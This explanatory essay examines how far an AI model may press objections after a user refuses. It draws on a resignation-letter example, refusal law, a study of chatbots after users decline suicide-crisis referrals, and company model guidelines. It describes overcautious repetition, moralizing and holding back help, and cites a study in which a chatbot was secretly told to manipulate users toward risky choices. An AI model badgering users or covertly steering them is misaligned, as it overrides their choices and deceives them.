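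Some changes of mind that AI brings about last at least two months. In a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, more than 2,000 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed, and GPT-4 Turbo argued against it for three rounds. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the drop was just as large two months later. In a much larger 2025 study of political persuasion by Kobi Hackenburg and his colleagues, less than half of the change in people's views remained after a month. This fading doesn't prove that the conversations wore anyone down, since people also forget arguments that convinced them. Participants in both studies had also agreed to discuss the subject, whereas Maya only wanted a letter.

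Passing the test doesn't prove that the influence was fair. The illusory truth effect can last for weeks, so a claim that seems true because it was repeated can still seem true after a good night's sleep. People also tend to defend choices they have already made. Asking what Maya would have decided if the subject had first come up in the morning is better than asking whether she regrets last night's answer.

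A few decisions can't wait until morning, and an assistant usually can't find out what a user would have said if she had been rested. But it can look for indirect evidence, such as what she said before she was tired, whether anything new came up before she changed her mind, and what she does the next day.

### Turn 5

Maya's "yes" in turn 5 easily passes the next-morning test. It matches what she said at the start and after each earlier objection, and the next day she is looking for flour. Neither of them learned anything from the question, because she had already given that answer.

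"Fine, forget the letter" would probably have failed. She would have reversed a decision she had defended several times, at the end of a long evening, in reply to a message that gave her no reason. She may have been having doubts for an hour, and the question let her admit them. If so, she would still have them in the morning, and she would lose nothing if the assistant had given her the letter anyway.

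Programs often ask "Are you sure?" before doing something irreversible, such as deleting a folder, and this is the best defense of the question. It doesn't apply to a resignation letter, because writing one doesn't send it. Maya can read the letter over breakfast and throw it away, so giving it to her leaves her free to apply the next-morning test herself.

The harm in her case is a few seconds of irritation, but a designer has to think about everyone who gets the question. Suppose it makes one exhausted user in fifty give up on something they would still have wanted in the morning. Hardly anyone would notice this in a single conversation, but among 100,000 exhausted users, 2,000 would have given in only because they were tired.

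## Whether high stakes justify persisting after a refusal

Asking "Are you sure?" isn't worthwhile if it makes one exhausted user in fifty abandon a resignation letter. Most people would put up with the irritation if the same question had a small chance of saving someone's life.

People disagree about how far high stakes justify persisting after a refusal. On one view, people have authority over grave choices in their lives as well as minor ones, so a clear refusal ends the argument whatever the stakes. On the other, the case for persisting is stronger when the harm would be worse or more permanent, when the person's ability to decide is in doubt, or when other people are in danger. English law on refusing medical treatment partly supports both views.

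### The right to make a grave choice

In the English Court of Appeal's *Re T* (1992), Lord Donaldson considered a young woman, Miss T, who had pneumonia and was 34 weeks pregnant. She twice told hospital staff she didn't want a blood transfusion, both times just after being alone with her mother, a committed Jehovah's Witness. Her condition worsened, and she was unconscious by the time doctors wanted to give her blood. A judge allowed the transfusion, and the Court of Appeal upheld his decision.

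Even so, Lord Donaldson affirmed that an adult with the mental capacity to decide may refuse treatment even if she will probably die without it. She may refuse for irrational reasons or for no reason at all. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* similarly presumes that people have capacity, and an unwise decision is not enough to show that someone lacks it.

Pugh (2024), in *Capacity, Autonomy, and Risk*, uses an example from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin to show that we don't defer to people only because they usually know their own interests best. A smoker may know that smoking is bad for him, and we still think the choice is his. If we respected choices only when they were good evidence of a person's interests, we would stop respecting them once they looked bad enough.

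A patient's right to refuse treatment does not prevent others from raising it again. Lord Donaldson said that doctors can try to persuade a patient to change her mind while she is still able to decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on suicide goes further and calls pleading with a suicidal person, or recommending counseling, "morally unproblematic", because it affects the person's plans only by engaging her reason.

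That seems right about a first plea but hasty about a tenth. The right to refuse treatment doesn't explain why a tenth is wrong, so anyone who thinks a refusal ends the argument also needs Davis's point about acting against a person's will.

### Severe and permanent harm

The encyclopedia's entry also gives the main reasons for erring on the side of life. Death is irreversible, and a person needs to be alive to have anything else of value. Someone who is stopped today can still make the same choice later. Suicidal impulses often pass, and many suicidal people are ambivalent and hope someone will intervene. These reasons can justify temporary interference, though the entry holds that coercion should be proportionate to how serious the person's intention seems. If they can justify some coercion, they can surely justify saying some things the person doesn't want to hear.

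Whether high stakes justify another message also depends on how the message changes the chance of harm. If one more message would irritate everyone who receives it but prevent one death in every 10,000 cases, most people would send it. If the tenth version of the message prevents nothing, the gravity of the harm gives no reason to send it. And if the repetition makes one person in 10,000 stop confiding in anyone, high stakes are a reason not to repeat it.

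Cholbi presses a similar point in the Blog of the APA's *From Paternalism to Suicide Prevention* (2025). He rejects the presumption that anyone who considers suicide may be subjected to preventive measures without consent unless someone shows otherwise. He accepts that such measures could be justified in principle, but he thinks they must meet three conditions and often fail at least one:

1. The person is in fact likely to attempt suicide. Known risk factors are so common that they produce many false alarms.
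2. The measure works, and works better than one the person would agree to. Cholbi reports that common clinical measures have modest effects and that people tend to benefit more from help they accept.
3. The person's life goes better overall as a result. Compulsory hospital admission, for example, can leave people with trauma and a sense of stigma.

His strongest examples involve compulsion, and a chatbot can't detain anyone. A false alarm matters much less when it only adds an unnecessary sentence about a crisis line. The second condition is more relevant to a chatbot, because it suggests that persistence helps mainly by making someone more willing to accept help.

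### Doubt about the person's capacity

Lord Donaldson also told doctors to consider whether a patient has enough capacity for the decision, saying that "the more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required."

Philosophers have found it puzzling that refusing a treatment could require more capacity than accepting it. In Pugh's example, Joe needs a safe operation that could save his life. On this view, he could be competent to accept the operation but not to refuse it, even though he has to understand the same facts either way. Some philosophers defend the asymmetry by comparing Joe to an acrobat who is competent to walk a tightrope only with a net. Pugh replies that walking a tightrope competently includes not getting hurt, whereas a person can make an autonomous decision that harms him.

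Pugh's solution is that a riskier decision may require better evidence that the person has capacity, but not more capacity. Similarly, a bank checks a customer's identity more carefully for a $60,000 transfer than for a $60 one.

If Pugh is right, high stakes give an assistant a reason to find out more before it relies on a refusal. It could ask what the user expects to happen or what she thinks the help would involve. It would learn almost nothing about whether she understood by repeating its recommendation.

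Lord Donaldson warned that tiredness, pain and depression make a person's will easier to overbear. These conditions are reasons to look more closely at a refusal, but also to distrust an agreement obtained by pressing the person. He asked whether a patient really means what she says or is saying it "for a quiet life."

*Re T* also shows that a refusal may cover less than it seems to. Miss T had asked whether the doctors could use something else instead of blood, and a doctor wrongly reassured her. The trial judge concluded that her refusal did not cover an emergency that might kill her. By the same reasoning, a user who declines a crisis line when she describes a passing wish to be dead has not necessarily declined it for the day she says she intends to act. Raising it again that day responds to a change in her situation, even if the assistant uses the same words.

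### Danger to other people

Mill held that a person's own good is not enough to justify interfering with her liberty. His principle allows interference when she endangers others, because her refusal can't settle a matter that also affects them.

Harm to others is a limited argument even against suicide. According to the encyclopedia's entry, a death may leave dependents without support, but this varies from case to case, so it shows at most that suicide is sometimes wrong.

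Danger to others doesn't always call for more arguing, either. If Maya planned to sell bread containing nuts without listing them, the assistant could object once and decline to write the label. A longer argument would be easier to justify if arguing were its only way to protect her customers.

### What chatbots do when users refuse help

Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection for suicide thoughts?* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) points out that current laws and testing frameworks don't specify what should happen when the user declines the referral.

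They ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies in September 2026. Each conversation had three stages:

1. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, using one of 15 openings that clinicians had written at three levels of severity: a passive wish to be dead, active thoughts of suicide, and some intent to act.
2. When the chatbot recommended outside help, the user declined. The first refusal was "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you." The user sent another refusal, up to ten in all, only if the chatbot's reply still contained a recommendation.
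3. The user asked to talk about something else and then sent ten messages about medieval history, whatever the chatbot said.

Outside help included crisis lines, clinicians, friends and family. The main measure, persistence, was the number of refusals after which the chatbot still recommended outside help.

Every conversation included a recommendation, and in 99.7% it came in the first reply. Gemini 3.7 Flash persisted most, through an average of 9.94 of the ten refusals, and Claude Opus 5.5 persisted least, with an average of 0.01. In at least half of their conversations, eight chatbots dropped the recommendation as soon as the user first declined it. But 27.4% of all conversations still contained a recommendation after the tenth refusal. Based on the study's percentages for each chatbot, five chatbots account for 601 of these 698 conversations.

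On the second view, persistence should rise with severity, and it did, but only a little. Chatbots sustained an average of 3.01 refusals after a passive wish to be dead and 4.27 after a disclosure of intent. Persistence varied much more between chatbots than between levels of severity.

Severity made a bigger difference after the change of subject. The chatbots returned to the recommendation in 68.4% of conversations that began with intent and 40.0% of those that began with passive thoughts. After adjusting for differences between chatbots, Nepal and colleagues estimated that the odds of returning to it were about ten times higher for intent, though this doesn't mean it happened ten times as often.

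In all five pairs of older and newer versions compared, the newer version persisted less. Persistence fell by about half in the two OpenAI pairs. The changes in the Claude pairs were tiny because the older versions' persistence was already close to zero. The data can't show the cause, and the decline is a loss only if the extra recommendations did some good.

### Repeating a recommendation and staying engaged

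A chatbot can drop its recommendation without dropping the subject, and it can do the reverse. Four of the chatbots show how far these come apart:

| Chatbot | Still recommending help after ten refusals (% of conversations) | Asked about the user's safety (% of replies after a refusal) | Asked what stood in the way of getting help (% of replies after a refusal) | Recommended help again after the change of subject (% of conversations) |
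|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 99.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.0 | 97.0 | 1.6 | 89.3 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.0 | 79.9 | 12.2 | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 76.0 |

Gemini 3.7 Flash scored almost perfectly on persistence, but it hardly ever asked whether the user was safe. No two of the 1,491 replies it wrote after refusals were identical, but they kept rewording the same recommendation. Claude Opus 5.5 scored almost zero on persistence, yet it asked about safety every time and usually raised outside help again later.

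The refusal stage ended at the first reply without a recommendation, so a chatbot that paused for one turn to ask how the user was feeling got the same persistence score as one that had given up. The results after the change of subject are a partial check on this, and they suggest that Claude Opus 5.5 had often only paused, whereas GLM 5.3 rarely came back to the recommendation.

The chatbots rarely asked about the refusal itself. Of 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek help, only 173 (2.0%) asked what was getting in the way. This count excludes replies that guessed at an obstacle and responded to it, for example by saying that a service was free and confidential. A guess can be useful, but telling someone that a service is free doesn't address a worry that nobody will understand them.

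In one scripted refusal, the user said that talking to someone else wouldn't fix the problem, and in another, that nobody understood them or ever would. A chatbot could have asked what had happened when the user tried to tell someone. This would differ from repeating the recommendation, because the chatbot's next message would depend on the answer. It would also be hard to call this badgering, since the user had said they wanted to keep talking and had refused only to talk to anyone else.

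Agreeing to keep talking also carries a risk. Chatbots that dropped the recommendation sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support (a rank correlation of −0.80, where −1 would be a perfectly reversed order). For someone who says the chatbot is the only one they can talk to, that may confirm the belief that is keeping them from other people. This finding is less secure than the others because a language model rated the replies, and three other models that rated a sample of 200 marked this behavior less often. One marked it in 14.5% of the replies it could rate, compared with 35.0% for the study's own rater.

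Nepal and colleagues think that dropping the subject after one refusal is hard to justify, but that repetition alone also fell short. They also think that nobody has tested which kinds of continued engagement lead people to seek help, and they don't say how persistent a chatbot should be.

Nepal and colleagues' study couldn't test this, because the user's lines were fixed. If a chatbot had asked a perceptive question, the next message would still have been a scripted refusal or, if the reply contained no recommendation, a request to change the subject. Real people explain themselves and sometimes change their minds. Nepal and colleagues also note that they used the models without the extra instructions and safety layers that consumer apps may add, that all the conversations were in English, and that only one person checked the ratings of the replies, on a sample of 100.

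### Gatekeeper training

Nepal and colleagues suggest that chatbots could borrow from gatekeeper training, which prepares ordinary people such as teachers to recognize someone at risk of suicide and help them get care. The best-known program is Question, Persuade, Refer (QPR). According to *Improving Suicide Prevention in Dutch Regions*, the clinical psychologist Paul Quinnett created it in 1995.

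The training is named for its steps. The trainee asks the person directly about suicide, persuades them to accept help, and connects them with it. To persuade them, the trainee finds out what keeps them from seeking help and works on that problem with them. *Saving and Empowering Young Lives in Europe (SEYLE)*, a trial protocol, describes the training for school staff as a two-hour interactive lecture and an hour of role-play. The protocol also argues that the doctrine of informed consent doesn't rule out persuasion.

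Much of the evidence concerns the trainees. *A mixed-methods evaluation of a large-scale online gatekeeper training* reports that more than 9,000 Dutch adults rated their knowledge and confidence higher after a course, but people often feel better prepared after any course. *Suicide prevention curriculum development for health and social care students* summarizes a more informative study, a randomized trial of QPR in which trained students improved in knowledge, confidence and skills. Both groups improved over time in making referrals and acting as gatekeepers, so those gains can't be attributed to the training. *Systematic review and narrative synthesis of suicide prevention in high-schools and universities* describes another QPR study, in which trained staff did not intervene with suicidal students significantly more often.

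Evidence that the training saves lives is harder to interpret. *Expanding the Question–Persuade–Refer (QPR) Evidence Base* cites research linking gatekeeper training to lower suicide rates, but adds that such reductions often have several causes and that it is more precise to credit the training with better knowledge, skills and confidence. Quinnett (2023), who founded QPR and so has an interest in it, considers the approach very promising in *The Certified QPR Pathfinder Training Program*. He also acknowledges that trainees refer people to services that may be understaffed or may not exist.

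That weakness matters for a chatbot too. A user who declines a referral because the local clinic has a six-month waiting list has a good reason, and a chatbot that doesn't ask won't learn it. None of these studies, however, tested what a gatekeeper should do after a refusal. The training offers a sensible model of persistence, but its effect on the person who refused remains largely unmeasured.

### Why the bakery is different

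Maya could lose $60,000 and a salary. She might need years to recover, but she could find another job and save again, and nobody else would bear the loss. Opening a bakery with enough money for ten months may be unwise, but it doesn't show that she can't decide for herself. Her exhaustion in turn 5 is a mild reason to doubt that she can, but she could still have slept on the decision once the letter was written.

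The two users also want different things from the conversation. The user in the audit refuses outside help and asks to keep talking, while Maya asked for a letter and wants to go to bed.

Suppose Maya's stakes were higher because her employer's health insurance pays for a medicine she can't safely stop taking. The assistant should tell her that the insurance may end with the job and ask whether she has other cover. If she replies, "I can't think about that now," the assistant would have good reason to ask what makes it hard to think about, even though she has clearly decided to leave. If she replies that a new policy starts the day she resigns, the assistant has nothing more to ask, even though the medicine matters as much as before.

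## Limits on how often, when and how an assistant may argue

Police officers, debt collectors and app designers all have reasons to keep asking people who have already said no, and judges and lawmakers have made rules about when they must stop. These rules don't fit an AI assistant exactly, but they show what a workable limit has to specify.

### Stop rules in law

In 1976, police questioned Robert Edwards about a robbery and a murder until he said he wanted a lawyer before making a deal. They stopped, but two detectives came to the jail the next morning, and a guard told Edwards that he had to talk to them. He confessed. In *Edwards v. Arizona* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors should not have used the confession. Once a suspect in custody asks for a lawyer, police may not question him again without one present unless he starts the conversation. In *Michigan v. Harvey* (1990),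 the Court explained that the rule keeps police from "badgering" suspects into giving up a right they have claimed.

One request for a lawyer is enough to stop the questioning, however few questions the police have asked. It is less clear what counts as the suspect restarting the conversation. In *Oregon v. Bradshaw* (1983), a man who had asked for a lawyer later asked an officer, "Well, what is going to happen to me now?" Four justices thought this reopened the subject, but said that asking for a drink of water or a telephone would not.

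The protection can also lapse. Under *Maryland v. Shatzer* (2010), police may try to question the suspect again once he has spent 14 days out of custody. The Court thought this gave him enough time to return to normal life, talk to friends or a lawyer, and recover from the pressure of being held.

Congress passed the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act in 1977 to end abusive collection. Regulators now presume that a collector is breaking the law if it calls someone more than seven times in seven days about one debt, or calls again within a week of speaking to them about that debt. Collectors must generally assume that calls before 8 a.m. or after 9 p.m. are inconvenient. If the person writes to tell the collector to stop, the collector may contact them only for a few purposes, such as warning of a lawsuit. The request doesn't cancel the debt, so a collector may have to stop calling someone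 who owes the full amount.

Article 25 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, passed in 2022, forbids online platforms to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate people or seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It lets the European Commission issue guidelines on particular practices, including repeatedly asking people for a choice they have already made, especially through pop-ups. The article sets no maximum number of requests and doesn't specify what would justify asking again. Under a companion law, the Digital Markets Act, if someone refuses to let one of the largest platforms combine their personal data, the platform may repeat the request for the same purpose only once within a year.

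Article 25 probably doesn't apply to Maya's conversation, because it covers services that spread users' content to the public. American consumer law applies more widely but has a narrower test. Dickinson (2026), in *Dark Patterns and Consumer Protection Law for App Makers*, cites Instagram's repeated request to turn on notifications as a borderline case. The request offers "Not Now" and "OK" but no "Never." Persistent requests that merely annoy people are legal, but they become unlawful when a reasonable user could conclude that an optional step is compulsory, whatever the designer intended.

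Police want a confession and collectors want payment, so they lose something when a rule stops them from asking. An assistant gains nothing from Maya's agreement and loses nothing by stopping. Only Maya could lose, if she needed to hear more. She can also close the window, while a suspect in a cell can't leave. An assistant therefore doesn't need a rule as strict as the one in *Edwards*, but it does need to know what ends an argument and what may reopen it.

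### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI released the latest version on October 29, 2026, and announced it in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The document is now organized around five values. One is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

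The OpenAI passage most relevant to Maya appears in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a commentary by Mowshowitz (2026). OpenAI writes that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants risks "paternalism or worse." It wants GPT to consider how a user might respond if shown overlooked consequences or given a chance to think more slowly. For example, if a user might regret sending an angry email, GPT may point this out and help the user reflect, but it must not act as if the user had already made the decision it predicts.

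A resignation letter is a lot like an angry email, so under this passage the assistant may tell Maya that she could regret resigning, but it may not hold back the letter because it expects her to change her mind by Friday. Mowshowitz sums up the approach as warning people, then letting them go ahead. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. A second warning is one such case. OpenAI lets GPT raise considerations "when appropriate" but doesn't say in that passage whether it may raise the same one again.

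The company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) gives an example of moralizing. A user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The good answer starts on the plan, while the bad one says that the user must address ethical concerns first. The example rules out moralizing before helping, but it includes only one reply, so it gives little guidance on moralizing afterward.

OpenAI mainly addresses the risk that other people might use its models for manipulation. The October 2025 *Model Spec* commits the company not to allow its models to be used for targeted or large-scale manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. Mowshowitz reports that these commitments haven't changed. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced an earlier version, also said that the models should avoid steering users with an agenda. That would cover the assistant secretly working for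 Maya's employer, but not one that openly repeats itself because it thinks she is making a mistake.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models asks Claude to point out when a course of action seems mistaken and then respect the person's decision. For example, if a user wants a software bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude may voice its concerns but should fix the bug as asked. The constitution lists unnecessary warnings, unrequested moralizing and condescension about people's ability to make informed decisions among the ways an assistant can be too cautious. It allows Claude to influence beliefs by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and treats influence that Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong.

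An assistant that sent Maya one good argument a day would easily pass that last test, since it would have nothing to hide. The remarks about condescension and unnecessary warnings are better grounds for objecting, but Anthropic doesn't say how many warnings are too many. Both companies ask for something like "raise it, then respect the decision," which is clear enough about turn 1 but leaves turns 2 to 6 open to interpretation.

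Both documents also describe the companies' aims, so neither shows how their assistants behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

### Five candidate limits

The arguments in the previous sections suggest five limits:

1. Object once, before taking any step that is hard to undo.
2. After that, reopen the subject only for a new reason, a change in the facts, an invitation or graver stakes.
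3. Don't reopen it when the user is tired, unless waiting would be costly.
4. Give both sides when offering an overall judgment or a list of reasons.
5. Never make help wait on agreement.

Each of them would sometimes give a bad result.

If an assistant may object only once, some people will miss the objection. Someone reading on a phone can easily skip a sentence under a letter. The assistant might also use its one chance to send Maya a dozen risks at once. Its objection should therefore cover the one or two considerations most likely to matter to her and appear where she will see it. If her reply shows that she has misread the figure, explaining it isn't a second objection. Frequent warnings can also be less effective. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Watchdog* that people get used to repeated warnings and stop responding to them. If every answer Maya gets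 includes a warning about her savings, she may skip the warning that the rent has doubled.

The timing of an objection depends on what the assistant is about to do. If Maya asks it to send the letter to her employer, it should object first, because she can't take the letter back. If she only wants a draft, it can give her the draft and the objection together.

An assistant can always find a new reason to argue. A bakery faces hundreds of real risks, and a language model could name a different one every evening. So a new reason should justify reopening the subject only if it could plausibly change the person's decision. When the assistant reopens the subject, it should also give any other reasons it already knows that meet that standard, rather than save them for after the next refusal. An invitation to argue has to concern the decision itself. If Maya asks, "Do you still think I'm making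 a mistake?", she wants an answer. If she asks where to buy flour, she isn't asking for the assistant's opinion of her decision.

An assistant can be justified in returning to a subject, even in the same words, if the stakes have risen since the user's refusal. For example, it may suggest a crisis line again if a user who declined one later says that they intend to act. Stakes that were already high at the refusal don't justify repetition, because the user has already taken them into account.

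It is risky to let an assistant decide that someone is tired. A nurse who works nights may be wide awake at 2 a.m., and most people dislike being told by a computer that they seem tired and should talk tomorrow. Keeping a fact from someone because she seems too worn out to handle it is also uncomfortably close to how David treated Rebecca in the diner. The debt-collection rules avoid guesswork by going by the time of day, but an assistant's users keep all sorts of hours. It would be better for the assistant to go by what users say about themselves, and so to believe Maya when she says she is exhausted.

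Even then, the assistant should delay only the argument. It should still give Maya her letter and answer anything she asks. Suppose it first noticed the bonus after midnight, when she was about to email the letter to her boss. By morning the money might be gone, so the assistant should tell her about the bonus in one sentence before she sends the letter. If she planned to hand in the letter on Monday, the assistant could wait until morning to mention the bonus.

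Giving both sides can mislead people too. If the evidence against a plan is nine times as strong as the evidence for it, two paragraphs of equal length make the sides look equally strong. The assistant should give each side the weight it thinks the evidence deserves. A plain fact, such as how long the money will last, usually needs no opposing argument.

Some people are later glad that someone got in their way, which is a serious argument for letting an assistant hold back its help. A night's delay would spare a few users from sending an angry email they would regret. But users can be protected without having to argue for what they want. The US Federal Trade Commission's Cooling-Off Rule gives people three business days to cancel certain sales made at their homes. The rule protects buyers by letting them change their minds, so the seller doesn't need to question them until they give up. Maya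 already has time to change her mind, since the assistant writes the letter and she decides when to send it.

Under the fifth limit, an assistant may still ask the user to confirm an irreversible step, as long as it accepts the answer, and may refuse outright to do something it shouldn't. The assistant may not let the user think that agreeing once more might get them the help.

### Whether the assistant should wait for "stop"

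All five limits depend on recognizing when a user has answered. The simplest rule would let the assistant continue until the user tells it to stop. The Supreme Court adopted a similar rule for police in *Davis v. United States* (1994), in which a sailor under questioning said, "Maybe I should talk to a lawyer." The Court held that this remark was too unclear to require investigators to stop. It acknowledged that the rule could disadvantage suspects who are frightened or who lack the language to ask clearly.

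The rule gives police certainty, but it depends on people being willing to say the words. A recent experiment suggests that many AI users would not say them.

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, recruited 488 Americans to ask a chatbot for advice. The researchers had told the chatbot to secretly steer participants toward something harmful, such as risky investments. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice warned 238 of them that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, labels marked the replies that used a manipulative tactic, and these participants could click to see how the tactic worked and what hidden aim it might serve. The researchers then sorted all 1,927 messages from these 238 people by what each message did.

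| What the participant's message did | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Told the chatbot to stop manipulating (8 messages) | 0.4% |
| Told it to drop a particular argument or framing (19) | 1.0% |
| Asked for the other side or for alternatives (106) | 5.5% |
| Refused something specific (127) | 6.6% |
| Disputed what the chatbot had said | 28.4% |
| Showed no resistance | 40.5% |

A message could fall into more than one group, and the table leaves out several groups, including requests for more specific advice (11.8%) and expressions of disbelief (5.4%). At most 27 messages told the chatbot to stop doing something. Even if each came from a different person, at least 211 of the 238 participants (89%) never told it to stop, although a notice on the screen had warned them about the chatbot.

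This doesn't mean that 89% of people would let an ordinary assistant badger them. Most people probably walk away when a chatbot annoys them, but participants had to send at least seven messages. Smith and colleagues had also told the chatbot to back off when someone resisted, which left participants with less to object to. Participants had picked topics they felt unsure about, whereas Maya arrived with her mind made up.

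The study supports the narrower conclusion that people who don't want something often show it without giving an order. Specific refusals, such as "I'm good with the paper," were nearly five times as common as commands to stop. The bottom row may also include some refusals, because the researchers counted very short replies as showing no resistance, and one of their examples is "just declining."

People who resisted least also tended to move furthest toward the chatbot's aim (a correlation of 0.28, where 1 is a perfect match). People who are hard to persuade may argue more, so this doesn't prove that resistance protected anyone. But if the pattern holds elsewhere, a rule that lets an assistant keep arguing until the user says "stop" gives the least protection to the people who are easiest to influence.

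Poonsiriwong and colleagues found a similar silence when they built manipulative replies into chats with 150 people and gave them a way to flag such replies as they went. Even so, 80% of participants flagged none. Many may not have noticed anything wrong. Maya would notice, but she might still find it ruder or more tiring to say "stop arguing with me" than to ask for the letter again.

Smith and colleagues conclude that users shouldn't have to defend themselves repeatedly, and that a refusal, a request for balance or an expression of discomfort should change how the model behaves. They were writing about a chatbot with a harmful secret, but the point also applies to an honest one. When a user hears an objection and asks for the help again, the assistant should treat the second request as the user's answer to the objection.

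In its March 2026 post, OpenAI separates defaults that a user can change only with an explicit instruction, such as truthfulness, from defaults that can shift with the context, such as tone. Whether to keep arguing belongs in the second group, and what the assistant believes about the savings belongs in the first. "Please write the letter" should therefore be enough to end the argument, but not to change the assistant's estimate of the savings from ten months to fifteen.

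The assistant will sometimes misread people this way. A user who types "whatever, just do it" may be hoping the assistant will try once more to persuade her. To allow for this, the assistant can mention once that she can ask to go through the money. She can then easily reopen the subject, and users who want to drop it don't have to argue.

### A fixed number or a judgment

A developer could set a numerical limit, such as one objection per decision. Users would know what to expect, and testers could check compliance by counting objections. OpenAI adds in its March post that an assistant rarely knows a person's whole situation, and that specific rules reduce the variation in how it treats similar requests.

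But a fixed limit doesn't account for what is at stake. It would treat Maya's second reminder about her savings the same as a second warning to someone who has misread the dose on a medicine bottle. A limit can also become an allowance, as when a debt collector who is allowed seven calls a week may well make all seven.

The alternative is to have the assistant judge each time whether another objection would be useful. Thoughtful people do this, and in Maya's case a good judge would have stopped after the bonus. But the assistant judging whether an objection is worth repeating is the same one that thought it worth making. Small errors also add up, because it has to make the judgment again with every message. If it wrongly decided to reopen a settled matter one time in twenty, it would interrupt the user twice on average in a conversation of forty messages.

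Developers could try to correct this by testing, but they would have to choose carefully what to measure. Dickinson warns app makers that a design can do best in a test because it confuses people. Similarly, if a company measured how often users reconsider after a warning, the most persistent version of its assistant might score highest by wearing them down.

The debt-collection rules suggest a compromise, because the seven-call limit is only a presumption. Collectors can try to justify exceeding it, and they can still be guilty of harassment while staying under it. A designer could similarly have the assistant object once by default and, after the user has answered, raise the subject again unprompted at most once. Further objections would require more serious stakes. Answering a question, correcting a misunderstanding or responding to "try to talk me out of this" wouldn't count toward the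 limit, since in those cases the user needs or wants to hear more.

Nobody appears to have tested whether one return is the right limit. The limit is mainly meant to reduce the damage when the assistant's judgment is poor. An assistant with good judgment will rarely need even one return.

### Counting across conversations

In turn 6, Maya comes back the next day and the assistant raises the ten months again. If it restarted its count in every conversation, it could do this every morning without exceeding its limit.

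Police tried a similar excuse in *Arizona v. Roberson* (1988). A man arrested for burglary asked for a lawyer, and three days later a different officer who didn't know about the request questioned him about another burglary. The Supreme Court refused to admit the man's statements, reasoning that police need procedures that let an officer find out whether a suspect has asked for a lawyer.

A company whose assistant remembers users has even less excuse, because it already has the information. In turn 6, the assistant remembers Maya's savings but acts as if it had forgotten her answer. A fair rule would require an assistant that keeps the fact behind an objection to also keep the user's answer to it.

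Even within one conversation, an assistant can lose track of which objections it has raised. OpenAI noted in the 2025 Spec that when a ChatGPT conversation grows too long, the system cuts part of the history, and the user may not know which part. The assistant could then repeat an objection without knowing it. A developer can prevent this by storing a short note outside the conversation history, such as "savings: raised, user has decided."

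Notes like this raise questions of privacy and control. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, says that OpenAI's new Spec has a section on using memory proportionately and with respect for privacy. In the Spec's example, someone comparing job offers has said before that predictable hours matter to them. The model may use this if it makes the assumption visible and lets the person correct it.

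That is good advice about working hours, but it backfires with objections. If the assistant wrote, "You've already told me you've weighed the ten months, so I won't mention them," it would be raising them again. Maya should be able to see and delete the note in her settings without being reminded of it in every conversation.

It is also unclear how long a settled decision should last. Police may ask again after 14 days out of custody, and large platforms may ask again within the year. Those periods exist because both have a legitimate interest in a different answer. An assistant has no such interest, so the passage of time alone gives it no reason to raise the subject again.

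A new decision can justify raising an old objection again. Suppose Maya asks the assistant two months later to look over a five-year lease. Her ten months of savings matter again, because the lease commits her to paying rent after the savings run out, and she hasn't yet decided to do that. The assistant may mention this once, as an objection to the lease. The fact has to bear on something the user hasn't settled, or an assistant could treat every purchase as a new decision. An order of flour doesn't qualify, because it commits Maya to nothing beyond the cost of the flour.

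### The six turns

The table applies the limits to the bakery case and notes the disagreements that remain.

| Turn | Verdict under the limits | What people could still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ten months of savings | Allowed, but the letter should have come with it | Whether the assistant should first have asked what Maya already knew |
| 2. The same figure reworded | Not allowed, since it adds nothing new and the letter is still missing | Whether a second attempt is a fair check that she has considered it |
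| 3. The bonus | One mention allowed, preferably in turn 1 and with the letter | Whether her two requests for the letter had already closed the subject |
| 4. Four risks | Not allowed, since they are unlikely to change her mind and the list leaves out the cafés | Whether the omission was manipulation, since she knew about the cafés |
| 5. "Are you sure?" | Not allowed, since she is exhausted and the question holds up the letter | Whether it was manipulation or only a thoughtless habit |
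| 6. Savings again, before the flour | Not allowed, since she had settled this and asked about something else | Whether any question about spending makes her savings relevant |

The limits rule out the messages in turns 4 and 5 whether or not they were manipulative, so the disputes about those turns affect how harshly to judge the assistant but not what it should have done. The dispute about turn 6 is also narrow, because the limits allow the assistant to raise a new fact relevant to buying flour, such as a supplier's large minimum order.

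At turn 2, asking users why they reject a reason, as Rini suggests, would identify some who say they have weighed a figure but haven't. The limits still let those users go ahead, because the assistant can't tell them from Maya without questioning everyone, and because they can ask about the money whenever they like.

Some people would object even to turn 1, arguing that Maya asked for a letter and should simply have received one. They might cite OpenAI's tobacco example, but its bad answer resembles turn 1 only in putting the objection before the help, and giving Maya the letter first would remove that similarity. The bad answer makes the user justify the business on moral grounds, whereas the ten months are a fact about Maya's own money that she can use or ignore.

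People disagree most about turn 3. Galley would think that keeping quiet about the bonus because Maya seemed determined was a kind of dismissal. Davis's test is whether she wanted to hear more, and she had asked for the letter twice. In this conversation, both could probably accept a finished letter with one line about the bonus underneath, since neither of her requests was about the bonus.

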